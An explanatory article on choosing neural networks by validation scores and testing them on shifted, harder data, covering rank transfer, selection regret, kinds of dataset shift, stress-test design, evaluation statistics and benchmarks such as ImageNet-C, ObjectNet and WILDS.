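# Choosing neural networks on simple data and testing them on harder, shifted data

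## What does it mean to choose a model on one distribution and test it on another?

Model selection is the step in machine learning in which a developer trains several models for the same task and picks one to use. The standard method is to hold back some of the data, score every model on it and pick the one with the highest score. This works well when the chosen model is then used on similar data, but often the data is different. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) mentions self-driving systems that struggle in unfamiliar light or weather, and medical systems that learned from one hospital's data and fail at another. When the data changes, all the models may lose accuracy, and the model that scored highest may no longer be the best of them. These effects have to be measured separately, because accuracy on the new data determines how well the system will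 work, while the models' ranking on it determines whether the choice was worth making.

### Training, validation and test data

A neural network uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a numerical measure of error, on a collection of labelled examples called the training set. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with the right answer, its label.

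Before training starts, the developer sets hyperparameters such as the number of layers, the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the strength of any penalty on large weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during a run. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing any of these gives a different network, so a single project easily produces dozens of candidates. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz count choosing hyperparameters, checkpoints and architecture variants as model selection.

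A network can do well on its training set by memorising it, so developers compare candidates on a validation set, which is not used in training. The winner's validation score tends to slightly overstate how well it will do on new data, because the top scorer out of fifty candidates ranks first partly through luck with those particular examples. A careful developer therefore keeps a third portion, the test set, and uses it only once, after choosing the network. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, trace what may be the first train-test split to Woody Bledsoe, who used characters handwritten by 50 people, training his recogniser on 40 of the writers and testing it on the other ten.

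Held-out data work because of a statistical guarantee with modest demands. Take K models fixed in advance, a loss between 0 and 1, and n held-out examples drawn independently from one distribution, meaning one source that produces inputs and labels with fixed probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality, added up over the models, then gives

probability that any of the K estimates is off by more than ε ≤ 2K · exp(−2nε²)

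With five models and 10,000 examples, all five measured accuracies lie within 1.6 percentage points of their true values with at least 95% probability. For a thousand models, the margin is only 2.3 points. The model that scores highest can be less accurate than the truly best model by at most twice the margin, because its score could be too high by the full margin and the best model's too low by the same amount. This guarantee doesn't cover models that a developer designs in response to earlier scores on the same data. Hardt and Recht show that the worst-case error for those models grows like √(K/n), up to a logarithmic factor, compared with √((log K)/n) for fixed models, where K is the number of models and n is the number of examples.

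The guarantee holds only for data from the same source as the held-out examples. Hardt and Recht describe generalisation in this sense as "doing well on more data from the same source", and their history of handwritten digits includes a case where the sources differed. In the original digits from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the training images came from Census Bureau employees and the test images from high-school students. A validation set taken from the employees' digits, however large, estimates accuracy only on employees' digits. The researchers who turned this collection into the MNIST benchmark removed the difference by mixing the two groups before splitting the data into training and test sets.

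### The procedure and three ways to score it

Call the source of the training and validation data the training distribution, P. A shifted distribution, Q, is a source of test data that differs from P in some stated way; "out-of-distribution data" is another name for what it yields. The developer has a candidate pool of trained models, h₁ to h_K, and a selector, the rule that picks one. The usual selector takes the model with the lowest validation loss:

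h_val = the h_i in the pool with the smallest L_val(h_i)

The quantity that then matters is L_shift(h_val), the loss of that model on data from Q. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues set up the problem this way in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026). They point out that Q can be much harder than P without making the choice worse, provided that validation ranks the models in roughly the same order as their loss on Q. If the order changes, a more precise validation score does not improve the choice.

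In terms of accuracy, let v_i be model i's validation accuracy and s_i its shifted accuracy. Three quantities describe what happens between them.

- The performance drop of model i is v_i − s_i. Its average over the pool measures how much the shift costs the models in general.
- Rank transfer is the Spearman correlation between the two orderings. Number the models from best to worst by validation score and again by shifted score, and let d_i be the difference between model i's two positions. Without ties, ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (K(K² − 1)). Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1.
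- Selection regret is the highest s_i in the pool minus the shifted accuracy of the chosen model, in other words what the developer lost by picking this model and not the best one available.

Measuring regret requires labelled data from Q, and so does guaranteeing a regret of zero. Choosing a model with those labels is called oracle selection. It serves as a reference point, but it is an unfair way to compare methods because the developer doesn't have those labels when choosing.

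### Five models, two tests

Suppose five models have validation accuracies from 95 down to 91, and two different shifted tests produce the scores below. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Validation | Test A | Drop on A | Test B | Drop on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ (chosen) | 95 | 70 | 25 | 62 | 33 |
| h₂ | 94 | 68 | 26 | 70 | 24 |
| h₃ | 93 | 66 | 27 | 66 | 27 |
| h₄ | 92 | 64 | 28 | 72 | 20 |
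| h₅ | 91 | 62 | 29 | 68 | 23 |
| Mean | 93 | 66 | 27 | 67.6 | 25.4 |

On test A the models score 27 points lower on average, but their order doesn't change, so rank transfer is 1, h₁ is still the best model and regret is 0. On test B the average drop is smaller, 25.4 points, but the five models now rank 5, 2, 4, 1 and 3. The squared differences in rank sum to 30, so rank transfer is 1 − 180/120 = −0.5. The developer who picked h₁ gets 62 when h₄ would have given 72, a regret of 10. Choosing by validation score therefore did worse than picking a model at random, which would have given 67.6 on average.

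The smaller drop can come with the worse choice because a loss shared by all the models doesn't change their ranking. Model j overtakes the chosen model i under the shift exactly when i's drop exceeds j's by more than i's lead in validation. h₁ led h₄ by 3 points in validation but dropped 13 points more on test B, so the regret is 13 − 3 = 10 points. What matters is therefore how much the drops differ compared with the gaps in validation, which are often small among the top models, from which the choice is made.

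Rank transfer and regret can also diverge, because a rank correlation depends on the order of every model in the pool but not on the size of the gaps, while regret depends on only two models. If the top two scores on test A are swapped, so that h₁ gets 68 and h₂ gets 70, rank transfer is 0.9 and regret is 2. If h₂ gets 90 instead, rank transfer is still 0.9, but regret is 22. Scores of 70, 62, 64, 66 and 68 give a rank transfer of 0 and no regret.

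The same thing happens with real models. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, trained 64 hyperparameter configurations on each of eight image-classification tasks and tested them all on a kind of image absent from training. Ordinary validation scores had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.874 with the shifted scores and a mean regret of 0.943 points. Two other selectors scored models on a training source left out for the purpose. One took the average score over the left-out sources and had a correlation of 0.824 and a regret of 2.063 points. The other also subtracted a penalty for uneven scores, and it ranked the models less accurately, with a correlation of 0.747, but made better picks, with a regret of 1.161 points.

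Regrets of about a point are somewhat uncertain because accuracy varies between training runs. When Zaveri retrained single configurations with new seeds on two further datasets, the standard deviation of their shifted accuracy was typically 2.3 points on one and 1.2 on the other. The best of the 64 measured scores is also partly due to luck, so measured regret tends to overstate the true loss. Because of this randomness, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their whole study three times, drawing new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits each time.

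Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculates how much regret a good correlation rules out when an easily run evaluator stands in for a real outcome that is harder to measure, as validation data do here. In one small example, two evaluators each have a correlation of about .954 with the real results of three robot policies on three tasks. Choosing a policy for each task by the first evaluator loses 6.7 points of success rate, while choosing by the second loses 20. AlpacaEval, an automatic test of chatbots, has a reported Spearman correlation of .98 with a ranking of 38 models by human votes, and Viola shows that with that many candidates even a correlation this high is compatible with any amount of regret. These are worst cases over all possible sets of scores, and typical losses are far smaller. Still, a developer who wants to know how much was lost by a choice should compute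 the regret rather than infer it from the correlation.

Which selection methods look good depends on whether we judge them by how they rank the models or by which model they pick. *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (2026) compares six methods for picking a vision-language model (one that handles images and text together) from a written description of the task. Ordering the methods by a standard ranking score gives nearly the opposite list to ordering them by the regret of their picks, with a rank correlation of −0.83.

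Regret can be large even for the best available selector. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that, in tests on new combinations of familiar attributes, choosing by ordinary validation accuracy fell 9.26 points short of oracle selection on average, even though it was usually the better of the selectors compared.

### What changes when the distribution changes

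A distribution over inputs x and labels y factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(y|x)P(x) = P(x|y)P(y), and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) clarified the confused terminology and gave the definitions that follow.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes but P(y|x) stays the same. For example, a sentiment classifier may move to a social network where people write about other things, but the same post would still express the same feeling. Under prior probability shift, or label shift, the label frequencies, P(y), change but P(x|y) stays the same. During an epidemic, more patients have the disease, but its symptoms don't change. Under concept shift, the relation between input and label changes but the distribution of inputs stays the same. For example,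 a salary that made someone a high earner in 1990 no longer does. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "covariate shift" only for problems where the input determines the label, as in card fraud, and "prior probability shift" only for those where the label produces the input, as disease produces symptoms.

They also set aside shifts in which both factors change, as rarer and too hard to solve. Later writers dispute that such shifts are rare. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, assume that real shifts combine changes in the inputs with changes in the labels given the inputs. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that the pure kinds of shift are too narrow for common tasks. The pure kinds are probably best treated as components of real shifts.

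Knowing which kind of shift occurred doesn't tell us whether the ranking of models will stay the same. Even a change in label frequencies, which looks like the mildest of the three, can reverse it. Suppose one model classifies 98% of class 0 and 90% of class 1 correctly, and a second classifies 91% and 95% correctly. With equal classes, the first model is more accurate, at 94% to 93%. If class 1 grows to 70% of the data, the second is more accurate, at 93.8% to 92.4%, even though the models are the same and neither model's overall accuracy changes by more than 1.6 points. Concept shift can cause larger reversals, because a model may have relied on a spurious feature, which predicts the label reliably only in the training data. In practice, the ranking sometimes holds, but not always. Rank transfer in the biological tasks of Nagarsekar and colleagues ranged from −0.10 to 0.77.

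### Shifted or harder?

Shift and difficulty are different properties, though people often use "out of distribution" and "harder" interchangeably. Shift is a relation between two distributions, while difficulty, in the sense useful here, depends on how well a model can do on a single distribution after training on it. The US Postal Service released a set of handwritten digits that, by Hardt and Recht's account, was a fair bit harder than MNIST and included some digits that people can't read. A developer who trains and tests on the postal digits has a hard test with no shift. Training on the postal digits and testing on MNIST introduces a shift toward easier data, and training on MNIST and testing on the postal digits introduces a shift toward harder data.

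In Moreno-Torres and colleagues' example of covariate shift, the test data are both shifted and harder. The training inputs form two clusters centred at −2 and 2, and the label changes near 0. In the test data, the clusters are centred at −1 and 1, so more inputs fall where the label is uncertain, and errors rise even though the rule relating inputs to labels is unchanged. If the clusters had moved outward to −3 and 3 instead, the shift would have been just as large, but the data would have been easier to classify.

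Cai and colleagues offer a way to separate the parts of a performance drop. Their running example is a model that predicts employment from census data, with 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. Write R_P(x) for the model's expected loss on input x when labels follow the training distribution, and R_Q(x) when they follow the shifted one. The two are comparable only for inputs that occur in both places, so the method introduces a shared distribution S, concentrated on inputs common to both. The rise in loss from P to Q is then the sum of three terms:

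1. (average of R_P over S) − (average of R_P over P)
2. average of R_Q − R_P over S
3. (average of R_Q over Q) − (average of R_Q over S)

The first term is large if Maryland has more of the kinds of people whose employment was already hard to predict in West Virginia. The second is large if people with the same recorded traits have different chances of having a job in the two states. The third reflects the kinds of people who rarely or never appear in West Virginia's data. To estimate S, Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to predict which state a record comes from, and give the most weight to records whose state it can't predict with confidence.

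Reweighting the old data may be enough to remedy the first term, while the second may need new labels or new input variables, and the third may need examples of the missing kinds. The calculation covers only one model at a time, so to learn why h₄ overtook h₁, a developer would have to run it on both and see which terms differ.

A cruder check that skips the decomposition is to train a fresh model on Q, if there is enough labelled data. If that model also reaches only 70%, the test is probably hard for models of that type however they are trained. If it reaches 95%, most of the drop comes from the shift.

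## How is a shifted, harder test built?

Designing a shifted test starts with a claim that the test could refute. For example, "This tumour classifier is as accurate at a new hospital as at the hospitals that supplied its training data" makes clear which data to collect and which scores to compare. "This classifier works in the real world" is too vague, because no particular result would contradict it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a testable claim like the first a contract. They call an evaluation a stress test if it uses specially designed inputs that could show the contract to be false.

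A developer choosing among models also needs to test whether the model with the highest validation accuracy is still the best one under the shift. Running only the chosen model on the shifted data gives its performance drop, but measuring rank transfer and regret requires scores for every candidate.

After writing down the claim, the designer picks the factor to change and varies it in steps, keeping the task and scoring the same. The designer also checks that someone or something can solve the shifted task.

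### Picking the factor

Some datasets record several attributes of every input, so a designer can choose exactly which of them shifts. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) did this in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* with pictures of simple shapes, among other data. The label is the shape, and the other attributes are its colour, its size and the colour of the background. A single attribute, such as the shape's colour, can shift in three ways. The training data may contain only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, which makes colour a spurious feature. Red shapes may be present but rare, or blue shapes may be missing from training. In all three cases, the test images come from one source, in which every combination of attributes is equally common.

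Researchers usually fix the training data and change the test. If they instead fix the test and change the training data, harder test items can't explain why a model does worse under one shift than under another.

Jeon and colleagues also combined shifts on different attributes, for 33 cases per dataset. Combined shifts usually hurt performance more than single ones, but when one shift was much harder than the rest, it largely determined performance and the others added little. Factors can also interact. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found that classifiers of satellite images differed in accuracy between world regions only when the test images also came from later years than the training images. Changing one factor at a time shows which factor lowers accuracy, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when two factors change together.

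### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three ways of building a stress test.

A stratified evaluation divides a test set into subgroups by some feature and compares the model's scores across them. It requires a record of that feature for each input, but no new inputs. Koh and colleagues did this with online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Standard models classified 92.2% of the comments correctly on average, but only 56.0% in the worst combination of toxicity label and mentioned demographic group.

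A shifted evaluation measures average performance on a new distribution. The designer can build one by applying a transformation T to each input and keeping its label, which turns (x, y) into (T(x), y), or by collecting new data with a different procedure or instrument. A shifted evaluation gives shifted accuracy directly, so it is the natural kind of test for computing regret.

A contrastive evaluation compares a model's outputs on matched versions of the same input. If the change should not affect the label, any disagreement within a matched set counts against the model, even when nobody has labelled the input. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) shows people and networks the same synthetic objects upright and rotated, with no background, so that only the rotation can cause a difference in performance. The experimenters rendered 180 random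 rotations of each object and selected some that a network called EfficientNet labelled correctly and some that it mislabelled. This is a reasonable way to find hard views, but it would be a poor way to rank EfficientNet against other networks, because EfficientNet's own mistakes determined part of the test.

### Altering old images or taking new ones

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and its 1,000-class version was for years the standard test of image classifiers. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made a shifted version, ImageNet-C, by using code to corrupt the validation photographs. They applied 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity, which gives 75 altered copies of the same set. The objects and labels stay the same,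 so comparing a network's answers on the original and corrupted pictures shows how much accuracy it loses to each corruption. The effects are not quite isolated, because they saved the results as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with added noise also has some compression damage.

Some corruptions hide more than others. Fog often obscures the object, while a change in brightness rarely does. To average over them, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For corruption c:

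CE(c) = (sum of the network's error rates over the five severities) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the mean over the 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage. A second measure, relative mCE, first subtracts the error on clean images from every term in both sums. mCE reflects accuracy on shifted data, while relative mCE reflects the drop in performance from clean to shifted data. From AlexNet to the later network ResNet-50, mCE improved from 100 to 76.7, but relative mCE hardly changed over that line of networks. Newer networks seem to have made fewer errors on corrupted images mainly because they were better on images in general.

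A developer choosing a model would look at the first measure. Of the seven networks compared, ResNet-50 did best on both clean and corrupted images, so choosing by clean accuracy would also have picked the best network for corrupted images. The order changed lower in the ranking. VGG-19 had a lower error rate than ResNet-18 on clean images (27.6% against 30.2%) but a higher mCE on corrupted ones (88.9 against 84.7).

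Corrupting images with software is easy to do and repeat, but it covers only damage that someone can program, and Koh and colleagues warn that robustness to synthetic changes may not carry over to shifts in real use. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) uses new photographs instead. ImageNet tends to show objects in typical positions against typical backgrounds, and a network can rely on those patterns to recognize them. For ObjectNet, crowd workers posed objects in their own homes, following random instructions for the background, rotation and camera viewpoint. They produced 50,000 images in 313 classes. To keep the task the same, Barbu and colleagues compared accuracy only on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Networks trained on ImageNet did 40–45% worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

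It is hard to say how much of that gap came from the three randomised factors. In a reanalysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), networks did about 20–30% better when they were shown only the part of the picture containing the object. The photographs from people's homes had more clutter than ImageNet's, so clutter had changed along with the three intended factors. Even on the most generous assumption, a gap of at least 15% remained. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) repeats that estimate and recommends measuring how well people do on ObjectNet, which would show how much of the gap a better network could close.

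### Separating the shift from the difficulty

Shifted test data can be harder than the training data even when the task stays the same. WILDS, a collection of ten datasets with shifts taken from real applications, includes a dataset of overhead photographs of wheat fields in which the model has to find each head of wheat. The training photographs come from Europe and the test photographs from elsewhere, including North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and densely packed heads are harder to tell apart, so a model might score lower on the new fields even if it had been trained on photographs of them.

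Training a new model on the shifted distribution, Q, would show how much of the drop comes from harder fields. A fair comparison would need as much labelled data from Q as from the training distribution, but Koh and colleagues never had that much. Where they could, they replaced part of the training set with examples from Q and tested the resulting model on Q. For wheat, the model trained on the mixed set scored 63.3% and the one trained on the original set scored 49.6%, so the shift caused at least 13.7 points of the loss. The true figure could be slightly higher, because a model that has to fit both distributions may do a little worse on Q than one trained on Q alone.

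Other datasets rely on the assumption that the training and test data are equally difficult. For example, the camera-trap data come from 323 cameras split at random between training and testing, so neither set should be systematically harder. The score, an average that gives rare species extra weight, fell from 47.0 to 31.0.

The same comparison can show that a shift isn't the cause of poor performance. Koh and colleagues left out two candidate datasets. The first covers police stops in New York, and the task is to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Models did much worse for some racial groups and locations. Training specifically on those groups didn't help, which suggests that their data were noisier, possibly because of biased policing. The second dataset covers where proteins bind to DNA in different cell types. No model they trained could fit all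 the cell types at once, even when all of them were in the training data.

Koh and colleagues also left out shifts that did little harm, such as changes of weather and location in a driving dataset where the task was to name the kinds of object present. Every dataset in WILDS shows a large drop in performance because they chose datasets that did. The collection is useful for comparing models under damaging shifts, but a developer can't use its average drop to estimate how often real shifts are damaging.

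### Can anyone solve the shifted task?

If a model trained on the shifted data performs well, a model of that type can learn the task, though it might do so through some spurious feature of the new data. Human scores help show whether the input still contains the answer. At the highest severity in ImageNet-C, level 5, the damage often hides the object. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses these corruptions to test methods for adjusting a network's internal representations, drops that level for this reason. Human scores also depend on viewing conditions. In some trials of the experiment on unusual poses, people saw each picture for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, and a low score under such a limit would not mean that the picture was unrecognisable.

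A person may also succeed by using knowledge that isn't in the training data. Koh and colleagues therefore require "potential leverage", meaning that the training data must contain information a model could use to learn to handle the change. Their tumour data come from five hospitals that stain tissue somewhat differently. Because the training set includes several of those hospitals, a model could learn that the stain doesn't matter.

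### Changing the factor in steps

A single shifted test shows that models fail beyond the training data but not where the failure begins. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) built a test with three steps for seven engineering datasets. The models predict a number, such as the strength of concrete, and an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the intervals.

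Each dataset has a shift variable with a physical meaning, such as the age of the concrete or the air temperature at a power plant. The first test uses an ordinary random split of data from the lower part of the range. In the second, the soft shift, each example goes into the training pool with probability 1/(1 + e^(1.5z)), where z is its shift variable in standard deviations from the mean. An example one standard deviation above the mean has an 18% chance of entering the pool, so the test data tend to have higher values but still overlap with the training data. The hard shift removes the overlap. Models train on concrete up to 28 days old and are tested on older concrete, or train on the coolest three quarters of a power plant's hours and are tested on the hottest quarter. Two datasets have no such cut-off, so the hard shift is a new kind of engine fault in one and the arrival of winter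 for an air-quality sensor in the other.

Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods, four of them neural networks and the rest mostly based on decision trees or Gaussian processes (which predict by similarity to the training examples). Eleven of the methods always give a finite interval. They tuned each method using only data from the training distribution and repeated everything with five seeds. They scored the intervals with the Winkler score, which is the interval's width plus 40 times any distance by which it misses the true value. Lower scores are better.

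| | Random split | Soft shift | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean coverage, worst to best of 11 methods | 0.81–0.96 | 0.81–0.94 | 0.40–0.75 |
| How often tuned settings beat the defaults | 59% | 58% | 49% |
| Correlation between a tuning gain in validation and the gain on the test | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

The last two rows concern model selection. Settings that did better in validation also tended to do better under the soft shift, to about the same extent as on a random split. Under the hard shift, validation gains were practically no help in predicting performance, so a developer might as well have kept the default settings.

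In the heating data, for example, the models were trained on buildings with glazing up to 25% and had to predict the heating load at 40%. A decision tree gives any input beyond its training range the same value as the nearest training examples, so two tree-based methods predicted an average load of 22.8, the figure they had learned at 25%. The observed average was 25.4, and a group of five neural networks, which continued the trend, predicted 24.5. Testing on held-out buildings from the training range does not reveal this difference between the methods.

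Lawal and colleagues also write that the methods' rankings disappear under the hard shift, but the evidence for this is weaker than their evidence about tuning. Their test found no consistent order across datasets under either the hard shift (p = 0.63) or the random split (p = 0.23), and with only seven datasets it could have missed a real one. The tuning correlations use 280 cases at each step and show a clear change.

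The steps are coarse, with only one cut-off per dataset and one strength of soft shift. Validation stops being informative somewhere between the second step and the third, but this design cannot show where. The seven hard shifts also differ in difficulty, with mean coverage of 0.46 on the five datasets where the models had to extrapolate and 0.81 on the other two.

### How many items, and compared with what?

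Accuracy measured on a limited number of items is an estimate. If a model gets a share p of n independent items right, the standard error of that share, meaning its typical distance from the model's true accuracy, is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 70% accuracy on 1,000 items, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 67% to 73%. Halving the error takes four times as many items. At the same accuracy, a subgroup of 50 items has a standard error of 6.5 points, so accuracy on the worst of many small subgroups is a very noisy measure.

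Two models should face the same items. Suppose that on 1,000 items the first model gets 72% and the second 69%. With a separate sample for each model, the difference of 3 points would have a standard error of about 2.0 and could easily be luck. When both models answer the same items, only the items on which they disagree matter. Let b be the number that only the first model gets right and c the number that only the second gets right:

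standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If b is 60 and c is 30, the standard error is 0.94 points, so the same 3-point lead is more than three standard errors. The standard error is smaller because of the 910 items that both models get right or both get wrong, since an unlucky draw of hard items lowers both scores together.

These formulas assume independent items, but shifted data often come in clusters. In the engine dataset, thousands of rows come from a much smaller number of engines, and rows from the same engine are similar. Lawal and colleagues calibrated some of their intervals (set their width using held-out data) first on whole engines and then on randomly chosen rows. With random rows, the intervals were too narrow and their coverage on new engines was 2–6 points lower, because the training data included other rows from the calibration engines. The tumour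 data have a similar limit because all the test patches come from one hospital. More patches from that hospital would give a more precise estimate of accuracy there, but little information about accuracy at other hospitals.

The standard error over items also treats each trained network as fixed. That is right for choosing which of several trained networks to use. Comparing architectures or training methods requires several seeds for each, because retraining changes the score. Zaveri found a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds on one dataset, which would give an average over five seeds a standard error of about 1 point. More seeds don't make up for having few datasets. Lawal and colleagues have 35 pairs of results for each method, from five seeds on seven datasets, and say that these tests show consistency only on those datasets.

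A score also has to be compared with a baseline that ignores the input. With k equally common classes, random guessing gets 1/k of the items right on average. A model that always picks the most common class has an accuracy equal to that class's share of the items, so if 70% of the shifted items belong to one class, 70% accuracy may mean that the model has learned nothing useful for the shifted data. In the tumour data the two classes are equally common, so the baseline is 50%, and the models lost more than half of their margin over guessing when accuracy fell from 93.2% to 70.3% at the new hospital.

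Other measures also have floors. A model that always gives the same answer passes every contrastive test of consistency. In the ship-engine data, a Gaussian process at its default setting covered every test point, but its intervals were twice as wide as the whole range of values. A ranking means little when the models score near the floor. In the yacht water-resistance data, the method with the best Winkler score under the hard shift covered only 32% of the true values, and Lawal and colleagues call every method unusable under that shift.

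### Contamination, bad labels and reuse

A test is shifted only relative to the data a model was trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Barbu and colleagues forbade any training on ObjectNet and put a red border one pixel wide around each image, so that anyone could search for copies in a training set. These rules are of limited help once developers train on images gathered from the whole web. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that such collections already contain blur, compression damage and most of the other corruptions in ImageNet-C, and that recent models' scores on the older tests were approaching the maximum. Nobody could tell from those scores whether the models had become more robust or had simply been trained on the corruptions. The benchmark replaces the old corruptions with six new distortions, designed to be absent even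 from web-scale data, and includes an experiment with human observers to measure how hard they are.

Contamination matters for model selection mainly when it differs between the candidates. If all of them start from the same pretrained network, it probably raises all their scores and may leave their ranking mostly unchanged. If they start from different networks, the candidate whose training data contained the most blurred photographs has an advantage that may not carry over to a new kind of damage.

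Label errors can also distort the results, because people make more of them on hard items. Suppose there are two classes and a share e of the labels is wrong, independently of the model's mistakes. A model with true accuracy a then has a measured accuracy of e + a(1 − 2e). If 2% of the validation labels and 15% of the harder test's labels are wrong, a model that is truly 95% accurate on both scores 93.2% and 81.5%, an apparent drop of almost 12 points. A true difference of 5 points between two models shrinks to 4.8 in validation and 3.5 on the harder test. Random errors like these preserve the order of the models but make it harder to detect. Systematic errors can change the order by favouring a model that makes the same mistakes as the annotators.

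Even ordinary items can have debatable labels. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) cites an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet's pictures have several plausible labels, though each has only one official one. When experts supplied all the acceptable labels, the differences between models shrank.

The third threat is choosing models by their test scores. If a developer checks each new model on the shifted data and keeps the one that scores best, that score will tend to overstate the model's accuracy. With 50 equally good models at 70% accuracy and 1,000 items, the top score would exceed the true accuracy by about 3 points if the models' errors were independent, and by somewhat less in practice because models tend to fail on the same items. Koh and colleagues supply separate shifted validation sets for development and ask people to use the test sets only for the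 final evaluation. They are most concerned about datasets like the tumour one, where it would be easy to tune a model to the single test hospital.

Heavy reuse of ImageNet's evaluation set seems to have done less damage than one might fear. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, Recht and colleagues rebuilt the dataset by the original procedure and found that well-known models did 11–14% worse on the new pictures but ranked in the same order. The gap was smaller for newer and more accurate models. If years of tuning to the old test had caused the gap, it should not have shrunk over time, so Recht and colleagues attributed it to small differences in how the pictures were collected. However, ImageNet's evaluation set is large, and a small shifted test offers much less protection against the effects of reuse.

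### What a score on one test says about another

Freiesleben and Zezulka treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument, like a psychological test, and ask which further assumptions each conclusion needs. If the usual conditions for held-out data hold, a score on ObjectNet supports a conclusion about more photographs taken in the same way, which they call generalisation. A conclusion about a different test, which they call extrapolation, also needs evidence that scores hold steady across related datasets and other reasonable measures of performance. A conclusion about object recognition itself needs an argument that the classes, pictures and scoring rule represent that task. They recommend stating the intended conclusion first, listing its assumptions, collecting evidence for and against each, and then narrowing the conclusion to fit the evidence.

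A model's accuracy on ImageNet often differs sharply from its accuracy on a new image dataset or on slightly corrupted images, so 80% on one test doesn't justify expecting 80% on another. The ranking of models has held up much better across new image datasets. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better, but not about how accurate they will be elsewhere.

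That conclusion is encouraging for model selection, but much of the evidence comes from very different models, such as AlexNet and ResNet, which are separated by years of progress. The candidates in one developer's pool are often within a point of each other, and a stable ranking of very different models doesn't show that close rivals will keep their order too. The evidence also doesn't cover other kinds of data, as the engineering results show. A developer who wants to rely on a ranking therefore needs evidence from models about as close in performance as the real candidates, tested under a shift similar to the one expected.

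## When does the best model in validation stay the best under a shift?

In image classification, where most of the evidence comes from, the model with the highest validation accuracy is often still the best under a shift, or close to it. The validation ranking is less reliable among models with similar accuracy, and it can be wrong when one model was trained on much broader data than the others.

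### Two rebuilt test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet, as described earlier, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new pictures from the larger collection that had supplied the originals. For ImageNet, they gathered 10,000 from the photo site Flickr and paid crowd workers to check them. They then scored about a decade's worth of models on the old and new pictures.

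Besides the drop on ImageNet already described, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. On both datasets, a straight line described the relation between old and new accuracy (in percent) well:

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × original − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × original − 20.2

Both slopes are greater than 1, so a lead on the old pictures tends to grow on the new ones. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed in first place, though its accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%. On ImageNet, the original winner (82.9%) fell to third, and the fourth-place model (82.5%) rose to first. But both scored 72.2% on the new pictures, so picking the original winner would have lost a developer less than 0.1 points of accuracy. With 10,000 pictures, the margin of error is about a point either way, so such small changes of rank may be chance.

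Recht and colleagues made two more ImageNet sets from the same Flickr pictures, changing only how often crowd workers had to accept a picture as showing its class. Compared with the original set, the models scored an average of 2.1 points higher on the pictures workers accepted most often, and 11.8 points lower on the set that matched the original's acceptance rates. The average drop depended heavily on this detail of data cleaning, but on all three new sets, plotting the models' accuracy against their accuracy on the original gave points close to a rising line.

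### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for such lines under many more shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models, including neural networks and older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests, and plotted each model's shifted accuracy against its validation accuracy. The table gives some of their results. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, so it is 1 if every model lies exactly on the line.

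| Training data | Shifted data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes, with pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Added fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Rendered objects (estimating their pose) | New lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
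| Camera-trap photos, pretrained models | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Camera-trap photos, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

Changing the hyperparameters, stopping training early or using as little as 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data moved models along the line for CIFAR-10.2 but hardly affected how closely they followed it. This is good news for model selection, because a developer's candidate models usually differ in these ways.

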